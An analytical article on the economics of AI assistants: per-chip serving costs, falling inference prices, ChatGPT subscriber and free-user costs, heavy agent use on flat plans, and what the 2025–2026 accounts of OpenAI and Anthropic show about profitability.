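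The hourly cost of an owned chip depends on how long it stays useful. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a server with eight B300s at $1.013 million, including the purchase, power, cooling and maintenance. This is about $2.89 per chip-hour, more than SemiAnalysis's estimate for the largest buyers. If electricity accounts for 27 cents of that and all other costs are a fixed sum, the hourly cost would be $4.64 over three years and $2.14 over seven. Total cooling and maintenance costs also grow with years of use, so treating them as fixed somewhat exaggerates the effect of a longer life. The table applies these hourly costs to the short chat.

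| Useful life of the chip | 20% utilisation | 50% utilisation | 80% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.25 cents | 0.10 cents | 0.06 cents |
| 5 years | 0.16 cents | 0.06 cents | 0.04 cents |
| 7 years | 0.12 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.03 cents |

Chips usually keep working longer than they remain competitive. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, with the GB200. For the same model and reply speed, a million tokens cost 59 cents on the H100 and 8.2 cents on the GB200, even though the H100 costs less per hour. The H100 would match the GB200 only if its hourly cost fell from $1.17 to about 16 cents, which would barely pay for its electricity.

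Customers still pay to rent H100s, although on this evidence the chips should now be almost worthless for serving large models. Sarı's median price for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The price of the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, and only the oldest group became cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings change from month to month, so a different mix of chips and providers may account for some of these changes. But chips were also scarce, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described high prices and almost no availability early in the year. Customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones, which can still serve smaller models that don't need a large rack.

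A seven-year life is therefore plausible while the shortage lasts. If supply caught up with demand, the H100's price could fall quickly towards the value of its output, and a company that had spread its hardware costs over seven years would have understated the cost of serving its users.

### Cheaper answers, larger tasks

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. In March 2025, Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which any model could match scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines had all come in the previous year, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

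Later estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used the price of running a whole benchmark, which also reflects how many tokens a model needs, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same range, and describes Epoch's earlier work as less than ideal evidence because it did not account for reasoning models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for that score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

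Serving cost has probably fallen more slowly than these prices. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any hosting company can offer. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that better models and software cut the price about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their more exact figure of 3.2-fold for science questions (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), and about 1.3-fold a year for hardware. Multiplied together, these give a fall of about 4-fold a year. The rest of the 5-to-10-fold fall may come from companies accepting lower margins, which they can't keep doing indefinitely.

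Software can also cut costs suddenly on chips that a company already owns. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* compares results from autumn 2026 with results on the same type of chip 30 to 60 days earlier. In all but one of the cases where it lists a change, the cost fell by 21% to 81%. In the other, it rose by 7%. Gains this large are probably most common soon after a model comes out, when engineers have had little time to adapt their software to it.

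Epoch AI gives reasons the long-term fall might slow. Models may need some minimum size to be good general agents. Small models trained to imitate large ones also tend to be brittle, and do better on benchmarks than in real use.

Users benefit fully from falling prices only if they keep asking for the same things, and many don't. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote out more reasoning. Longer tasks also raise the cost. Epoch AI cites an average request of about 6,000 input and 800 output tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while the median input in SemiAnalysis's AgentX sessions is 140,000 tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that this kind of agent work now dominates production traffic, although more than 95% of its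 context comes from the cache.

A small shift towards agents can cancel out a year of falling costs. Suppose someone sends only short chats, which cost 0.12 cents each to serve, and then starts delegating one request in 20 to an agent at 12 cents. The average cost per request rises nearly sixfold, to about 0.7 cents. Even if all serving costs fell fivefold over the same year, the company would spend slightly more on this person than before.

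Hardware, particularly memory, has also become harder to get. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 and costs about a quarter more per hour to own, but it processed up to 2.8 times as many tokens in SemiAnalysis's test because the extra memory allowed a more efficient arrangement of the model. AI companies therefore have good reason to buy memory even at high prices. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis said the price of the fast memory used in AI chips was still rising. In December, the market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half of all available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). If this continues, the hardware part of the yearly improvement could shrink or even reverse for companies buying new chips.

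### Why a list price is not a cost

Since AI companies rarely publish serving costs, people often use API prices instead. At GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices, the short chat costs 0.7 cents, roughly six times the estimate for rented chips, and the agent task costs about 59 cents, roughly five times the estimate. The difference is not a reliable measure of OpenAI's profit margin, because the estimates are for a different model and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing GPT-6.2 Sol needs.

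Margins also vary a lot between sellers. Many companies can host an open model, and Erdil found that in 2024 they seemed to charge less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Only a few sellers can offer a leading closed model, and they have more freedom to set the price. Epoch AI guessed in May 2026 that OpenAI kept about half of its API revenue after serving costs, while Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K2.6, charged little more than its costs. A company could also temporarily sell below cost to win customers.

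Prices don't always follow costs. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out that the makers of closed models tend not to change the price of older ones, even though better software and chips have usually made them cheaper to run. The price of OpenAI's fastest mode doubles in March 2027, but the cost of running it seems unlikely to double then.

One list price also has to cover requests with very different costs. A token written at the end of a long document costs more than one written at the start of a chat, because the chips must read more context to produce it. Erdil notes that most sellers charge a fixed rate for each kind of token, based on a typical mix of requests. A customer who sends longer requests than average may therefore cost the company more than the price is based on, and one who sends only short requests may cost it less.

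In a shortage, the list price of a leading model could rise even as the cost of running it keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while several rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold. If demand keeps outgrowing capacity, Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models.

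## Do subscriptions cover the cost of serving all users?

A short chat costs only about a tenth of a cent to serve, but more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and over nine in ten of them pay nothing. Subscriptions pass test 1 only if subscribers pay enough to cover the cost of serving free users as well as themselves.

### How many people pay

OpenAI's latest figures, from a press briefing on December 2, 2026, were more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve users. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* took the numbers from Bloomberg, and Faisal took them from Business Insider.

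The new total includes business plans, while the 50 million that OpenAI announced in February covered only consumers, as Kowalski (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*. OpenAI's February announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), separately mentions more than 9 million paying business users. Including them gives a comparable February total of about 59 million, so the paid base grew by about 70% in nine months rather than doubling.

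ChatGPT grew from 15.5 million paid subscribers at the end of 2024 to 20 million in spring 2025, according to Palazzolo and Efrati's *ChatGPT Revenue Surges 30%*. By July 2025, about 35 million people paid for Plus or Pro, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030*.

| Date | Paying | Weekly users | Paying share | Plans in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 35 million | 700 million | 5% | Plus and Pro |
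| February 2026 | 50 million | 900 million | 5.6% | Consumer plans |
| February 2026 | 59 million | 900 million | 6.6% | Consumer and business plans |
| December 2026 | 100 million | 1.2 billion | 8.3% | Consumer and business plans |

The current share of users with a consumer plan must be below 8.3%, but OpenAI has not published the split between consumer and business plans. If business plans had stayed at 9 million, the consumer share would be about 7.6%. If they had roughly doubled to 20 million, it would be 6.7%. Some people probably have both a personal plan and a seat at work.

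In 2025, OpenAI projected that ChatGPT would have 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030 and that 8.5% of them would subscribe, according to Reuters. ChatGPT has nearly reached that percentage already if business plans are counted.

No other company has disclosed a paying audience on this scale, according to Faisal. The Chinese technology columnist 数码速览 (2026) reported in *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* that Claude's paying users doubled between January and August 2026, while its free users grew by 60%. If both figures are right, the share of Claude's users who pay rose by about a quarter, but the starting share can't be determined without totals. The calculations below therefore use ChatGPT.

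### How much a free user can cost

Suppose twelve people use an assistant and one of them pays $15 a month. Serving the subscriber costs $5, which leaves $10 for the other eleven. The company breaks even if each of them costs no more than 91 cents a month. More generally, subscriptions cover serving cost when:

s × (p − c) ≥ (1 − s) × f

A share s of users pay, and the company receives an average of p a month from each subscriber after any app store fees. It costs c a month to serve a subscriber and f a month to serve a free user. Subscriptions cover the cost of serving all users as long as f is no more than s × (p − c) ÷ (1 − s).

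The $15 and the $5 are assumptions, and the limit is sensitive to both. If only one consumer in 15 paid, each subscriber would have to support 14 free users instead of 11, and the limit would drop to 71 cents.

App store fees reduce subscription revenue further. Apple and Google have traditionally kept 15% to 30% of the price of subscriptions bought inside phone apps. If half of subscribers buy that way and the store keeps 30%, OpenAI receives $12.75 of the average $15.

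Cheaper plans could matter more than either. At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that Go would grow about 36-fold to 112 million subscribers during the year, according to The Information. It expected Plus to lose 80% of its subscribers, leaving about 9 million, and Pro to double but remain below 1% of the total. Go costs $8 in the US and around $5 in countries such as India. If the average Go subscriber pays $6 and the average Pro subscriber pays $200, this mix brings in about $8.60 per subscriber, or $7.33 after the same app-store fees.

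| Case | Paying share | Received per subscriber | Cost per subscriber | Most a free user can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paid plans | 1 in 12 | $15.00 | $5 | 91 cents |
| Consumer plans only | 1 in 15 | $15.00 | $5 | 71 cents |
| With app-store fees | 1 in 15 | $12.75 | $5 | 55 cents |
| With OpenAI's forecast mix of plans | 1 in 15 | $7.33 | $3 | 31 cents |
| Same mix, heavier use | 1 in 15 | $7.33 | $5 | 17 cents |

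The forecast implies that Plus had about 45 million subscribers at the start of the year and Go about 3 million. Together with half a million Pro subscribers, they would have paid about $1 billion a month at list prices. The 122 million subscribers in the forecast, 2.5 times as many, would pay about the same total. OpenAI hoped to make up the difference with advertising.

It is unclear how much of this has happened. OpenAI had only just passed 100 million paid subscribers in December, including those on business plans, so it was probably well short of 122 million consumer subscribers. It also hasn't disclosed how many people moved from Plus to Go. In the US, each person who moves reduces monthly revenue by $12, and each free user who subscribes to Go adds $8, so OpenAI needs three new Go subscribers to offset every two who move from Plus.

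The average price may also fall because of where new users live. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries. A chat costs about as much to serve in Lagos as in Chicago, but fewer people in Lagos can afford US prices.

### What a free user does cost

The best public evidence on use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans up to July 2025. UNU's summary of that study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, reports more than 2.5 billion messages a day from over 700 million weekly users, or about 107 messages a month for each weekly user. The figure for free users is probably somewhat lower, because subscribers are likely to send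 more.

Epoch AI's earlier figures, from when ChatGPT had 300 million users, put the average at about 100 messages per user a month, so it barely changed while the number of users more than doubled. Individual users seem to send more over time. In a sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages six months after signing up than at first. New users probably send fewer messages and keep the average down. If so, the average should rise as growth slows, and a free user might send 160 messages a month.

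The 50% increase may be too high for this purpose. OpenAI left out people who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account, and did not explain how it treated those who stopped sending messages later. If it left them out too, part of the increase comes from less keen users leaving. The figure also does not show how many subscribers cancel.

In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the standard model for free users. Luna is the smallest model in its family, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) gives Luna's API prices as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At these list prices, a short chat with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 0.08 cents.

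| Average use per month | Cost at Luna's API price |
|---|---|
| 107 short chats | 9 cents |
| 160 short chats | 13 cents |
| 160 chats, one in ten with 5,000 tokens of output | 21 cents |
| 160 chats, each with 27,000 tokens of context | 94 cents |

The last row is an extreme case. It assumes that nothing comes from the cache and that every message reaches the context limit, which is the most text the model can take into account at once. Before August, OpenAI set this limit at 27,000 tokens for free users' ordinary chats. Most chats are far shorter, so 10 to 25 cents a month is a more plausible range for text.

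A monthly cost of 13 cents per free user is well below the limit of 55 to 91 cents that applies when the average subscriber pays around $15. At that cost, serving 1.12 billion free users would take about $145 million a month, while 80 million subscribers paying $15 would bring in $1.2 billion. The margin is much thinner with the forecast mix of plans. If free users cost 21 cents each, OpenAI would exceed the 17-cent limit in the heavier-use case.

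Images, file uploads and voice add to these costs, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much free users use them. If they doubled the cost of the user who costs 21 cents to serve, to about 43 cents, subscriptions would still cover it at $12.75 per subscriber, but not at $7.33.

These estimates use a list price that OpenAI cut by 80% on July 30, 2026. At the old price, 160 short chats would have cost 64 cents. OpenAI said improvements to its serving software had reduced costs by 20%, which explains only a small part of the cut. Either the old price included a large margin, OpenAI had made other savings, or it accepted a thinner margin to win customers. The new price is still plausible, because the estimate for a short chat on rented chips was 0.12 cents with a very large open model, and Luna is probably much smaller.

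### What unlimited free chat implies

A week after the price cut, OpenAI announced that it would remove the limit on text messages for the Free and Go plans but keep the limits on uploads, images and other tools (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). It also introduced a Think button, which lets free users ask Luna to reason for longer.

This is good evidence that an extra text message costs OpenAI very little. Someone who sends 200 short messages a day would cost about $4.80 a month at Luna's list price. If one free user in 100 did this, the average monthly cost per free user would rise by about 5 cents. The average person sends about four messages a day, so the old limits probably didn't affect most people.

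OpenAI's decision to remove the limit is weaker evidence about the total cost of a free user. The company made the change when it moved free users to Luna, so the decision doesn't show whether it could afford to give them unlimited use of a larger model. OpenAI may also have been willing to lose money on extra messages, because they give it more chances to show ads and may persuade some people to subscribe.

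The columnist who reported on Claude's growth attributed the change to competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek, noting that one of its models processed three times as many tokens as Luna on OpenRouter in the second week of August. That lead is a poor explanation for the change, because OpenAI had announced the change the week before. OpenRouter also mainly serves developers, whose choices may have little to do with those of ChatGPT's free users. Still, many competitors offer free assistants, and a strict message limit would give OpenAI's users a reason to try them.

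Unlimited free chat could also reduce the share of users who pay. People who subscribed only to avoid running out of messages no longer need to. Go now offers unlimited text on the same model as the free plan, so its main attraction is higher limits on everything else. The number of paying users kept growing through the autumn, but OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it would have grown faster under the old limits.

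### What people pay for

Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The number of work messages also increased, but more slowly. The shift continued through December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), which reported on an OpenAI sample of 100,000 conversations.

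Work makes up an even smaller share of conversations in some of ChatGPT's large markets outside the richest countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that work accounted for 18.5% of conversations in its Indian sample, compared with 27% worldwide in the earlier study. Earning money online was among the five most common kinds of work conversation in India, Pakistan and Brazil.

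People who pay more for ChatGPT use it more for work. The same Chinese column, citing an OpenAI analysis of more than seven million messages, reported that work made up 26% of use among free users and 58% among Pro subscribers. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the finding by Chatterji and colleagues that work use is more common among educated people in highly paid professions. OpenAI's usage data also leave out its coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), so they probably understate how much Pro subscribers use its models for work.

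A good part of what OpenAI counts as consumer revenue may therefore come from people who subscribe because of their jobs. This makes them more willing to pay, but also more expensive to serve. A programmer may have an agent running all afternoon, which uses much more computing than answering a request for a recipe.

### Heavy users on flat plans

A subscriber on a flat plan pays nothing extra for each additional task. This rarely matters with chat, because people's reading and typing speed limits how much they use. Agents can keep working while the subscriber sleeps, and a person can run several at once. In autumn 2026, OpenAI began giving Pro subscribers multiple agents that work on parts of a task in parallel, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

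A high price does not guarantee that a subscription covers the cost of serving its users, because it attracts the people who plan to use the service most. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 Pro plan because people were using it much more than the company had expected. He gave no figures, but if heavy use caused the loss, it came from the cost of serving users rather than from training or salaries.

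Anthropic had a similar problem with its coding agent, Claude Code. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions, on top of its five-hour limits, because some subscribers were running Claude Code continuously. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. One person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. If that usage was worth $20,000 at API prices and cost a fifth of that to serve, Anthropic spent $4,000 on this person, which is what 20 subscribers on the same plan pay in a month.

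The break-even condition shows how many heavy users a plan can support. Suppose OpenAI receives $15 from each subscriber, and each subscriber covers the cost of 14 free users at 13 cents each. An ordinary subscriber has 500 short chats a month and gives an agent ten tasks. A heavy subscriber uses as many tokens a month as Hausfather did with coding agents. The table compares the earlier estimates for rented chips with the API prices of GPT-6.2 Sol.

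| | Estimated cost on rented chips | API list price |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscriber | $1.80 | $9.40 |
| Heavy subscriber | $72 | $360 |
| Left over from an ordinary subscriber, after free users | $11.40 | $3.80 |
| Share of heavy subscribers at which the plan breaks even | 16% | 1% |

The true costs are probably closer to the first column, because API prices include a margin. In either case, a small minority of subscribers can determine whether the plan makes money, and the cost of serving free users matters much less. Doubling the cost of a free user to 26 cents would reduce each subscriber's contribution by $1.80. If another 5% of subscribers became heavy users, the average cost per subscriber would rise by $3.50 even at the lower estimate.

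The number of people who use agents is already large enough to matter. OpenAI's agents had 10 million weekly users in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). That is about a tenth of the number of paid plans in December, though not all of those users necessarily pay, and most of them surely use far fewer tokens than Hausfather. OpenAI's own staff are an extreme example of where this could lead. In July, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens they used each week. Staff have little reason to limit their use because they don't pay for their tokens, but the same is true of subscribers on a flat plan who are below their limit.

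### How limits change the calculation

A limit puts a ceiling on the cost of each subscriber. The average cost then depends on how much of the allowance people use:

average cost per subscriber = cost of a fully used allowance × average share of it used

If a full allowance on a $20 plan costs $40 to serve and the average subscriber uses an eighth of it, the average subscriber costs $5 to serve. The company makes money on that subscriber even though it loses money on everyone who uses the whole allowance. If average use rises to a quarter, the average cost doubles to $10. The company can then raise the price, shrink the allowance, or wait for serving costs to fall.

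In November 2026, OpenAI announced a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, which could raise average use. When the allowances were separate, someone who only used ChatGPT's reasoning models left the whole Codex allowance unused. Now the same person can use all the tokens on one product. According to the investment research firm Sacra, OpenAI was also planning to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes so that users would not have to switch between them. That would make it easier for someone who came to chat to delegate a task to an agent.

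Tokens are a much better measure of cost than messages. Under a message limit, a one-line question and a request to analyse a long report might count the same. A token limit accounts for the extra work the second request takes, which makes the cost of serving someone who uses their full allowance more predictable.

More expensive plans are another way to handle heavy use. People who reach the limit on a $20 plan can upgrade to a larger one, which brings the price closer to what it costs to serve them. But if the larger plan gives more use per dollar, as OpenAI's $500 plan now appears to, the provider depends on subscribers leaving a larger share of their allowance unused than on the smaller plan.

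For a company with few free users, the cost of subscribers matters even more. If a quarter of an assistant's users each paid $15 a month and cost $5 to serve, the remaining money would cover up to $3.33 a month for each free user, far more than text chat is likely to cost. But if heavy coding raised the average subscriber's cost to $15, nothing would be left to serve even a few free users. Anthropic may be closer to this position than OpenAI, since Claude is so popular with programmers and Anthropic had to introduce weekly limits.

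## What do the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show?

Estimates from token prices suggest that subscriptions can cover the cost of serving an assistant's users, as long as few subscribers run agents all day. Company accounts can be used to check these estimates because they include every chip the company rented and every dollar its customers paid. However, their totals combine consumers, businesses, free users and research.

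### OpenAI's revenue and costs in 2025

OpenAI is still private, but its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 leaked in June 2026. Ed Zitron, a journalist and a critic of the AI industry, published the main figures, which the Financial Times verified. The amounts below come from his article, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026).

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
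|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Operating margin | −237% | −160% |

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion. After subtracting the cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of delivering a service, it had $5.57 billion left, or 43% of revenue.

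OpenAI appears to pass test 1 (whether revenue covers the cost of serving all users) comfortably, but, as with the invented company Harrier, the result depends on whether it records the cost of serving free users under cost of revenue or under marketing. Zitron's figures do not settle which it does, but they limit how much the choice could affect the result.

| Free-user serving cost recorded under sales and marketing | Margin after serving everyone |
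|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| $0.65 billion | 38% |
| $2.87 billion, half of the line | 21% |
| $5.73 billion, the whole line | −1% |

The last row can't be right, because the sales and marketing line also covers advertising and sales staff's pay. The second row is based on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Microsoft received $6.05 billion of the cost of revenue, or 81%, but only $0.53 billion of sales and marketing. If Microsoft also supplied about 81% of the computing for free users, that computing accounts for at most $0.65 billion of sales and marketing. The true figure would be higher if OpenAI served free users mainly on other companies' chips, which is possible. Even so, OpenAI very probably passed test 1 in 2025.

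The accounts also support the earlier finding that an ordinary user is cheap to serve. OpenAI's whole cost of revenue comes to 89 cents a month for each of the roughly 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025. That figure includes the cost of serving subscribers and API customers, who use far more computing than most free users.

OpenAI failed test 2, which adds training, research, staff and all other running costs. Research and development alone cost more than the year's revenue. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of that spending, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training models. Even without any research and development spending, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion, because sales and marketing costs grew fivefold while revenue grew three and a half times.

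Zitron called OpenAI's condition "deeply concerning" and could not see how it would become sustainable, given how quickly its losses were growing. People who think inference is profitable can point to the same accounts, which show that gross margin rose by 14 percentage points in a year and research spending fell from 211% of revenue to 147%. On this reading, OpenAI sells its product for more than it costs to provide and has chosen to spend the proceeds, and much more, on better models.

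The two readings match on 2025 but differ on the effect of growth. At a gross margin of 43%, OpenAI would have needed about $62 billion of revenue to cover that year's research, marketing and administration, nearly five times its actual revenue. At its current growth rate, OpenAI could eventually cover these costs, but only if they grow much more slowly than its revenue.

### Why the net losses are so much larger

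Zitron gives a headline loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives $60.4 billion. Both figures are correct, and both are much larger than the operating loss.

| OpenAI, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Rise in the value of convertible interests and warrants | +41.55 |
| Interest and other items | −2.12 |
| Net loss | 60.35 |
| Part that falls on other owners within the group | −21.82 |
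| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.53 |

Convertible interests and warrants give investors a right to shares. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for notes that convert into a million shares, and the share price then rises from $1,000 to $3,000. The notes are now worth $3 billion, so what the company owes the investor has grown by $2 billion. The company has to record that increase as a loss, even though it has paid nothing and its business has presumably been doing well.

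The last step in the table normally divides a loss between the parent company and outside investors who own part of a business within the group. Zitron was unsure what the step meant and described it as removing costs, but it involves neither cash nor costs.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 arose in much the same way. About $72.4 billion came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion from agreements to sell such notes, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. The operating loss was only $693 million.

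These charges matter to existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert. They don't affect whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of running an assistant, so operating results are the right figures for tests 1 and 2.

### Faster growth at OpenAI, and then a pause

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Adjusted results usually leave out pay in shares and some unusual charges, so the full loss was probably larger.

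OpenAI's loss shrank from 150% of revenue to 109% between the two quarters, but its adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, to about $20.9 billion, while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. To cover costs at that level, OpenAI would need annualised revenue of about $84 billion.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). Two flat months are not much evidence of a lasting slowdown, because one new model can bring in many customers. Revenue had also grown so quickly during the summer that, even if the annualized rate stayed flat, the fourth quarter would bring in about $12.5 billion, 25% more than the third. If costs stayed at their third-quarter level, OpenAI would still lose $8.4 billion in the fourth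 quarter. It expected to use up $45 billion in cash over the whole year.

### Anthropic reaches break-even

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, covers the period up to June, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. The table combines figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*. Some amounts are differences between published totals.

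| $ billion, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| All other operating costs | 3.01 | 5.03 | 7.66 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic more than passes test 1. Its revenue exceeded its total computing costs in all three quarters, and *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that those costs include training as well as serving. At the start of 2025, Anthropic earned only 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

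These figures give a rough minimum for Anthropic's gross margin. All computing took 48% of revenue in the second quarter, and Anthropic would subtract only part of that to calculate its gross margin, so the margin was at least 52% unless the company has other large direct costs. Before the filing came out, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for that quarter. That now looks too low, though the estimate may have counted cloud partners' fees as a direct cost.

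Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* uses a far higher figure. The 85% can't be what remains after all computing costs, because that was 42% of revenue in the third quarter. It would have to leave out training and perhaps other costs. It can support the claim that inference is profitable, but it isn't relevant to test 2.

Anthropic passed test 2 in the second quarter and narrowly failed it in the third. The company attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to computing and donation charges. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

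*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own adjusted margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Excluding an unusual donation is reasonable, but share-based pay is a regular cost of employing people. Anthropic is therefore better described as near break-even than as clearly profitable.

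The rise in computing costs matters more than the donation. Computing costs rose by 32 cents for every extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third. Some of the increase probably went into training, and Anthropic should rely less on short-term capacity as its long contracts begin. But if much of the increase came from serving new customers, margins will stay lower than the second quarter suggested. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

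Anthropic's cash flow is better than its operating result. Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly because its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. That figure had reached $6.6 billion by the end of September.

Optimistic assumptions about how long chips last can't explain these results, because Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing and records the cost as it uses the chips. It spent only $482 million on its own equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). But Anthropic has begun to buy chips for data centres that other companies operate. It will spread their cost over several years, so its profits will depend partly on how many years it chooses.

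Some of the revenue may also disappear. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that outside experts suspect many of these customers were querying Claude in huge volumes to train their own models. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue.

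### How much comes from consumers

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on November 4, 2026 that businesses now bring in more than half of the company's revenue, according to a report in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*). Business sales had overtaken consumer sales only recently, after new models and the ChatGPT Work agent came out. OpenAI therefore still depended mainly on consumers in 2025, which makes the 43% gross margin in that year's accounts fairly good evidence that consumer revenue can pass test 1.

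Test 2 is much harder for consumer revenue to pass alone. If consumers bring in just under half of $50 billion a year, or at most $25 billion, they covered at most 30% of OpenAI's adjusted third-quarter costs, which were equivalent to $84 billion a year. The true share may be lower, since the earlier rough estimate of $1.2 billion a month from consumer subscriptions comes to about $14 billion a year, or 17% of those costs.

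A fair calculation would count only the costs that consumers cause, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose that annual consumer revenue is $25 billion and that serving consumers, including those on the free plan, takes 57% of it, the same share that cost of revenue took across the whole company in 2025. About $11 billion a year would remain for marketing, staff and research. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development alone in 2025, so consumers could make a large contribution to such a bill but could not pay all of it.

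Anthropic does not publish its consumer revenue, but it reports subscription revenue separately from revenue billed by usage. The figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article in which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 went through the notes to the accounts. The third-quarter figures are the nine-month totals in Sacra's summary minus the first-half figures.

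| Anthropic | Usage | Subscriptions | Subscriptions as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $13.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 22% |

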